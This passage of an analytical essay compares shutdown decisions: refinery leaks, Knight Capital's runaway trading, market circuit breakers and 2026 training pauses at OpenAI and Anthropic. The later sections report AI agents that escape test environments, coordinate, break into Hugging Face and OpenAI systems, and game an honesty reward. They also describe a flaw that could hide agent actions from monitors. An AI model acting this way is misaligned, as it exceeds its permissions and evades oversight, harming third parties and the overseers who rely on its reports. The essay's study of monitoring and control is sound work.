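Dividing the shutdown into stages makes an early start easier to justify. Suppose a leak has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, and a complete shutdown costs 15 and prevents the harm. The expected harm is only 10, so even an operator who bears all of it will keep the plant running. Now suppose the first stage, reducing the feed and emptying the leaking line, costs 2 of the 15 and prevents 60% of the harm. That stage is worthwhile because it avoids an expected harm of 6 at a cost of 2.

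The operator can then investigate from a safe distance. If the leak proves harmless, the plant returns to normal after a loss of 2. If the estimated chance of an accident rises to 50%, the remaining expected harm is 0.5 × 40 = 20, and completing the shutdown is clearly right because it adds a loss of only 13. The operator no longer has to choose between doing nothing and accepting the whole loss at once. This works only if the plant can safely pause between stages and the early steps reduce the danger. At Richmond, reducing the feed still left hot oil in the line.

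Restarting is also risky, which is a fair argument against stopping for every small leak. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit. A shutdown plan therefore needs a restart condition and a safe procedure for meeting it.

Sensors can start some shutdowns automatically, so that no one needs the courage to order them. But the leak at Richmond would have been hard for sensors to detect, and someone had to notice the puddle and understand what it meant. If each drip was about a twentieth of a millilitre, 40 drips a minute was less than a 500,000th of the flow through the pipe, far too little for an ordinary flow meter to detect.

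After the fire, Chevron introduced a leak response protocol to guide that decision. Staff clear nonessential people from the area, and specialists meet at a safe distance to establish the oil's temperature, whether it could ignite by itself and the pipe's corrosion history. The protocol also describes leaks that require a shutdown. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a leak like the one in 2012 would now require one. If an employee cites this rule to call for a shutdown, a manager who wants to continue has to explain why it does not apply.

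## Knight Capital and automatic trading halts

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares the firm did not want, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff could have disconnected the software from the market, but this stop was discretionary, so someone had to decide to use it. Stock exchanges also use automatic stops, which halt trading when prices have fallen by a fixed amount, even if people want to continue.

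### How the software went wrong

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router named SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if anything switched it on.

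In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off flag. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. On the eighth server, the flag would switch on Power Peg instead.

The morning of 1 August went as follows:

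1. From about 8.01 am, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
2. The market opened at 9.30. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without end.
3. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.
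4. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.
5. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

By then 212 customer orders had produced four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

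The attempted repair was reasonable. Engineers commonly go back to the previous version when new software malfunctions, and that usually works, but here the previous version contained the fault.

### How much was unwillingness?

Knight had a strong financial reason to stop because it paid for the unwanted trades itself, unlike an operator who bears only a small share of the harm. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have turned customers away and embarrassed the firm, but even if that had cost $10 million, it would have cost less than an average minute of further trading.

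Knight's staff more likely left the router running because they didn't know what was causing the problem than because someone refused to disconnect it. The SEC describes no argument in which somebody proposed disconnecting and somebody else refused. Senior people could see from the opening that something was wrong, and that was enough to justify a stop. Knight was able to disconnect the router, but they seem to have treated the incident as a fault to repair while it kept running, because nobody had told them when to disconnect it. The SEC found that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to cut a faulty system off from the market.

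Knight's monitoring tool displayed positions but not their limits, so a viewer had to know the limits by heart. It gave no automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted positions built up on 1 August had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. If they grew at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and even an automatic stop set at $100 million would have triggered in about 41 seconds.

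Events in the preceding year are better evidence that Knight was unwilling to add a control, though not strong evidence. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. One of its trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded set profit and loss limits, so the firm knew how automatic stops worked. But the SEC describes Knight's reviews as incomplete and does not say that the firm chose to go without a control to save money.

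### The market access rule

American law already required Knight to have an automatic stop. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are mistaken in price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

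The rule also requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. Before that, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. Now a client in the middle of a profitable trade has to ask the broker to lift its limit. The broker has less to gain from the trade than the client does, though it still earns money from the client's business. When a broker's own software goes wrong, as Knight's did, the firm that controls the checks is also the one trading.

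Under the rule, the broker chooses the limits and judges whether its controls are adequate. Knight's compliance staff and business units had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One control rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It could not catch large numbers of duplicate orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

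Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's reasons for caution. It may have mattered more to other brokers. The law firm WilmerHale advised its clients in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* to consider whether their own controls were robust.

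### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an automatic trading halt worked before anyone understood what was happening. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9% between 2.32 and 2.45 pm. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in those 13 minutes a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic system at CME, the exchange operator, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

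Five seconds can matter because many investors leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale lowers the price and may set off the next order. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CME designed the pause to break this chain. During those seconds, other traders could enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, though the company runs the pause and so has an interest in saying it worked. But the official investigation, which Drum (2010) quotes, also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause. Prices might still have turned without it, and we cannot rule that out from a single episode.

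The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51, by then in a rising market. The pause therefore worked without the seller's cooperation and without anyone having to identify the cause. Knight's staff, by contrast, kept the market connection open while they looked for what was wrong.

CME's pause covered only futures. About 14% of American securities fell by 10% or more from their price at 2.40 pm, and some traded at one penny. Exchanges had a market-wide halt for shares, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow. Even a fall that large would not have triggered it, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2.30 pm and the plunge began at 2.32.

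The SEC responded with halts for single stocks, which it later replaced with price bands called Limit Up/Limit Down. For a large company's shares, the band normally runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

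### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

Regulators also revised the market-wide halts. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3.25 pm.

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. The times and prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the brokerage regulator FINRA, with advisers from six financial firms.

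| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 am, one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 securities stopped trading each time. The system needed no human command, like the onboard computer that destroys a straying rocket. CME's staff, however, had to halt the related futures by hand after hearing of the breach on a conference call. The rule gave them no discretion, and they halted trading on all four days, about a minute after each breach. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

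The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, though the exchanges were assessing their own system. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices became less volatile after reopening. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the same four halts and also favours them on balance, but its findings are more mixed. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose, and buyers came back to the stocks that had fallen most.

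### China's four days

China introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index triggered the 5% halt at 1.12 pm and reached the 7% limit within seven minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the first halt came at 9.42 am and the second at 9.58, about a minute after trading resumed, so the market was open for a total of 13 minutes that day.

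The China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the halts on 5 January, writing that the market needed time to adapt (Shine, *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*). Two days later it suspended them. Its spokesman said that the halts were not the main reason for the slump but that their "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one (Fortune, 2016). Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) called them the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

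Analysts told Fortune that China's two thresholds were too low and too close together. The American figures for 2020 support the criticism that they were too close. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 fell more than two percentage points beyond its first threshold. If the second threshold had been only two points beyond the first, as in China, the American market would have closed early on all three days, assuming traders had behaved the same way.

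The timing of the halts may also have been unlucky. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) points out that a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Some analysts expected those shareholders to dump more than one trillion yuan of shares, which gave other investors good reason to sell first, with or without a halt.

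### The magnet effect

Critics of China's rule suspected a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it about. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. In the model, people who need to trade will normally spread their orders over time. If a halt seems near, they trade at once to avoid being unable to trade during it.

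Suppose a fund has to sell some shares today. By waiting until the afternoon it gains 1, from a better price, if the market stays open, and loses 4 if a halt leaves it holding the shares. If *h* is the probability of a halt, waiting is better only when

(1 − *h*) × 1 is greater than *h* × 4,

so the fund waits only while *h* is below 20%. As the index approaches the threshold, *h* passes 20% and the fund sells. Its sales push the index closer to the threshold, which may persuade a more patient fund to sell too. Every fund is acting sensibly, and together they cause the halt they feared.

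Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became significantly more likely as the index neared a threshold, while ordinary falls became no more likely and general volatility stayed about the same. In a comparison period without halts, closeness to the same level had no such effect on jumps. They also found that traders wanted to trade more urgently near the threshold, while the supply of offers did not grow. They write that no major news reached the market during the four days, but this overlooks the approaching end of the sales ban. That could explain why prices fell, though it explains less well why jumps became more likely near the threshold. The sample is also small, at four trading days.

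The evidence from March 2020 mostly points against the idea that an approaching halt makes prices fall faster. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group noted that on 11 March the index fell by 6.07% and then turned back before reaching the 7% threshold for a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, but prices can also fall faster in a panic unrelated to a halt.

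These four days are a poor test because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. On 16 March, traders had one second to rush to trade before the halt. The index approached the threshold slowly, over about two hours, only on 18 March.

Earlier research is also divided, and most of it concerns limits on single stocks. The theory suggests that trouble is more likely when a halt lasts until the next day than when it lasts 15 minutes, because traders have much more to fear from the longer halt. China's second threshold closed the market after a fall of only 7%. The American equivalent is 20%. The index has not fallen that far under the current rules, so the Working Group drew no conclusion about that threshold.

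### Who sets the threshold

American exchanges created their first market-wide halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%. They have changed the thresholds repeatedly since.

| Year | First threshold | Higher thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% and 20% |

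The halts first took effect on 27 October 1997, when the second of them closed the market for the day after a fall of about 7%. Many people thought this an overreaction. The first halt that day came after a fall of 4.54%, and SEC staff counted 11 earlier days since 1945 on which the Dow had fallen that far. Its threshold of 350 points equalled 5.4% of the Dow when the exchanges proposed it. The Dow had since risen, so a smaller percentage fall could trigger the halt, although nobody had decided that it should. The exchanges switched to percentages and raised the thresholds, then lowered them again after the crash of May 2010 failed to trigger a halt. In 2016 an advisory committee's panel cited China and proposed going back to 10%. The Working Group rejected this after the experience of 2020.

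With an automatic stop, nobody has to decide under pressure whether to halt trading, but people still argue about where to set the threshold and who may change it. Nobody on the trading floor in March 2020 had to defend stopping the market, but people had argued about the threshold for more than 30 years. Who has the power to change the threshold matters as much as its level. American exchanges need the SEC's approval to change it, and the revision after May 2010 took two years, whereas China's regulator dropped its rule in an evening. That speed was useful if the rule was harmful, but a regulator with the same power could also remove a good stop because investors were angry about it.

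South Korea has used its trading halts far more often. On 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange stopped trading for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It had done so only six times before 2026, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The first threshold is a fall of 8% that lasts one minute, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), so a momentary bad price does not stop the market. A milder measure, the "sidecar", comes first and suspends selling by computer programs for five minutes while other trading continues. On 7 July the exchange used the sidecar at 10.23 am, but this did not prevent a full halt at 1.51 pm.

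### AI agents with brokerage accounts

In 2026 several American platforms began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents that trade for them. At the broker Robinhood, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude can buy and sell shares from a separate account without asking first. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* quotes the company's warning that such strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

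These customers can choose to stop their agents and have a strong reason to do so, because they bear the losses. Finder's *What happens to your money* reviewed the terms of five platforms and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agents. But the notification arrives after the trade. On 22 February a bot named Lobstar Wilde, which was not connected to a brokerage, mistakenly sent a stranger everything it had instead of a small tip in cryptocurrency. By its own account, this was about a quarter of a million dollars. A limit on payment size would have prevented the loss, but a disconnect button would not have.

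The market access rule still applies to any broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange, because it covers orders written by programs as well as by people. It can block an order that is far too large, but not a foolish purchase that the customer can afford.

Regulators have so far mostly issued guidance. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report treats AI agents as an emerging risk and stresses human oversight, according to Betancourt's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI And Cyber Risk Management And Governance* (2026). *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), by the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, covers checks on orders before they reach the market and discusses AI. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* says the briefing is not binding. Jarvis's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (2026) reports that in June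 2026 Democrats on a US House committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of AI agents at retail brokers, including who is accountable for them.

Some platforms offer their own automatic limits. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers cap an agent's capital and the size of each trade. Under the market access rule, a trader who wants a higher limit has to persuade a broker, but a Coinbase customer sets the caps alone and can presumably raise them after a few profitable weeks.

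## How OpenAI and Anthropic halted their own systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training and testing for safety reasons while competing to release the most capable models. A developer that stops training may fall behind its rivals, which is a greater loss than the few trades a customer may miss by disconnecting a trading agent. These decisions are therefore the best recent evidence of what AI companies do under strategic pressure, although most of that evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

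### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

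Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published in August and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give the following sequence:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was.
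2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
3. On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The next day staff discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it, took it offline and began to rebuild it with tighter controls.
4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were back on the internet minutes after midnight (UTC).
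5. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
6. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was.
7. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
8. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the ExploitGym runs. It connected them to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

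OpenAI began to stop the runs eight days after the break-in started and 22 days after its on-call staff had let a run continue. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then, but the halt still protected OpenAI, because agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

Staff could have ended the run on 27 June, and they had evidence that something was wrong. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons for letting it continue. They may not have recognised the danger, because an alert about hacking during a hacking test can look like a sign that the test is working. It is also unclear who had the final say, and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run. The decision to continue looks more like a mistake than unwillingness to stop, but the published record does not rule out reluctance to interrupt the evaluation.

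The restart on 7 July is a real example of the choice that Conitzer described for the morning after a shutdown. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and strengthened the barrier, but it switched the system back on before it understood the significance of its agents cooperating and reaching the internet. Within about a day, the agents had found another way out.

OpenAI took longer to stop all the related work than to stop the evaluation. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research models behind the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more saved copy. This is the difficulty Perez raised, that halting AI agents at one point can leave the rest running. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the whole company by type of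 agent or task.

### The August pauses

OpenAI next paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

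The trade publication Forkast called this the first time a leading AI company had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. That may overstate what happened, because it is unclear whether the run had begun. In August OpenAI described the run as "planned", but it later wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". Delaying the start of a run is a weaker test of an operator's willingness to use shutdown controls than interrupting one, because nobody has to switch anything off.

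Most of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of delaying the training.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. It had already slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the attack and that OpenAI voluntarily told the White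 House about the delay. However, OpenAI had a concrete reason for caution, because a different model from the same family had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The cost of delaying Astra is as hard to estimate as the cost of the training pause. The news agency AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after Axios reported the delay. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the delay was.

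### A default in favour of pausing

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they did not see a need to stop it. The same uncertainty would now lead to a pause. Staff still decide whether to stop, but OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

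OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so they may perform worse against something new than they did in the replay. The replay also could not test how staff would respond to an alert. Staff had received one two weeks before the real break-in and let the run continue.

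### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the run was still going while staff investigated, so these 18 minutes cover only the time until human review began.

OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun on 20 September. The news agency Press Trust of India dated the escape to the same day, so OpenAI seems to have acted within hours, whereas it took eight days in July.

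Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, and others found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the faults they found and now trains these models without internet access. It published an account of this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

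OpenAI relied on its own judgment in deciding to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI systems, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had still not verified the fixes by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

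Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

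Holding back a release protects customers, but it does not by itself stop the model from running inside the company. OpenAI also lost less by doing this than a company with nothing else to sell would have, because the original GPT-6 Astra was already on the market.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two times the company intervened in its own training before the summer's incidents became public. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. It was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had produced them.

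In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. These are the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks, and staff had been adding them faster than they could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and put each one back only after someone had fixed it. At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

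These measures show that a developer will slow down somewhat even without pressure from a public incident. But they also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because a model that learns to game its rewards is a worse product.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

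Anthropic was slower to notice problems in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, so the earliest problem apparently went unnoticed for about three months.

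After these incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It does not give the dates of these pauses. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause. Some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

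To resume testing, outside evaluators had to commit to practices that included checking that the test environment was sealed, stating clearly what the model must not do, and monitoring the model in real time. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built an automatic stop that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

An automatic stop works only if its trigger detects the danger. Anthropic was willing to act on test results, but it acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could misbehave this severely.

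### The stops compared

| Stop | Who noticed | From event to halt | Halted | Kept running | Known cost | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Its own staff | About three days of training | One training run, briefly | Not given | Three days of training | Changed tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Its own staff | Not given | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Not given | A month without new environments | New certification for each repaired environment |
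| OpenAI, 19–29 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | Eight days from the start of the break-in | ExploitGym, then all work with the research models | Customer products, other research | $4–15 million in computing for the investigation (outside estimate) | Case-by-case approval under new controls |
| Anthropic, summer: cyber evaluations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Outside evaluations and, briefly, its own | Released models | Not given | Partners' commitments and automatic blocking |
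| Anthropic, summer: training | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Riskier environments, for several weeks | Other training | Not given | New monitoring, manual review for some |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI, after the July attack | Start date not given | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Customer products, other research | "Great cost", no figure | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
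| OpenAI, until 28 August | OpenAI, after the July attack | Start date not given | Largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | Delay, no figure | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Automatic monitoring, then a person | Review after 18 minutes, wider pause apparently the same day | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Customer products, apparently | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs and no internet access |
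| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Before release | Planned October release | Internal use unclear | Delayed sales, no figure | OpenAI's safety standards |

### A withdrawn pledge and calls to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, the same month it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

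The argument for the change is that pausing alone may not make the world safer, because less careful competitors carry on and may take the lead. A two-week pause would put a developer with a one-week lead a week behind, while one with a three-month lead would stay well ahead. The exception therefore applies in the closest races, where strategic pressure is greatest and a promise would have been most useful. Anthropic can still pause in those races, and its conduct since February suggests it might, but it would not be breaking a promise if it didn't.

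Anthropic now wants an arrangement that would slow all the leading developers together. It says a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but preventing an industry-wide race in which everyone cuts corners requires coordination with governments. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for such coordination. The company wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism as soon as possible, and verification would make the agreement credible.

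Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

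Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down because companies could make such decisions individually. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. The White House also opposed a slowdown. President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News.

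The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support Zuckerberg's view, since both companies stopped work without an agreement. As far as the public record shows, neither knew in advance that the other would pause its training. But OpenAI's two broad pauses lasted only 14 and 11 days, and a company could hope to make up that much lost time. They are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if making a model safe took six months and a competitor was about to overtake it.

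Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. A slowdown that affected everyone equally would preserve the companies' current ranking, which suits OpenAI and Anthropic better than a company trying to catch up, such as Meta. That is a reason to judge a proposed agreement by whether outsiders can check it and whether it would bind the leaders too, though it doesn't make either side wrong.

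### Do the companies stop when it costs them?

Some of these decisions suggest that the companies will halt their own systems even at a loss. Anthropic acted in February and April on problems that had not harmed anyone outside the company. In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models because of an escape it considered limited and contained, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it.

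The events of July support a less favorable interpretation. OpenAI stopped only after the victim had contained the attack and announced it, and Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Each company decided how much to halt, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

An operator that stops only some of its systems is not necessarily reluctant to use its controls. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If that is right, shutting down ChatGPT in July would have inconvenienced millions of people for little gain in safety. Halting the research models and leaving the products running was a reasonable choice, though OpenAI made the measurement after the incident.

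The delay in July is more troubling, but much of it seems to have come from people who didn't recognise the danger or didn't pass on what they knew. OpenAI acted much faster in September, perhaps because it had learned from July or because it had more to lose. After the attack on Hugging Face, ignoring a second escape would have been far more embarrassing. In the decision model, public attention had raised the share of the harm that OpenAI would bear. If that explains the change, OpenAI may become less willing to halt its systems once attention fades.

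Publicity may also have directly influenced the September pause. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents at about the time the pause became public. The escape on 20 September explains the timing more simply, but the company could have considered both.

Companies' announced pauses cannot settle whether they use shutdown controls when they have reasons not to, because outsiders do not know how many alerts did not lead to a pause. Suppose a cautious company pauses after 80% of the severe alerts that its staff cannot explain, and a reluctant company pauses after 20%. If the cautious company had four such alerts and the reluctant one had 15, each would pause about three times, and outsiders could not tell from the pauses which company was more cautious.

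A full log would distinguish them quickly. If it showed ten unexplained alerts and seven pauses, that result would be

(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.2⁷ × 0.8³) = 4⁴ = 256

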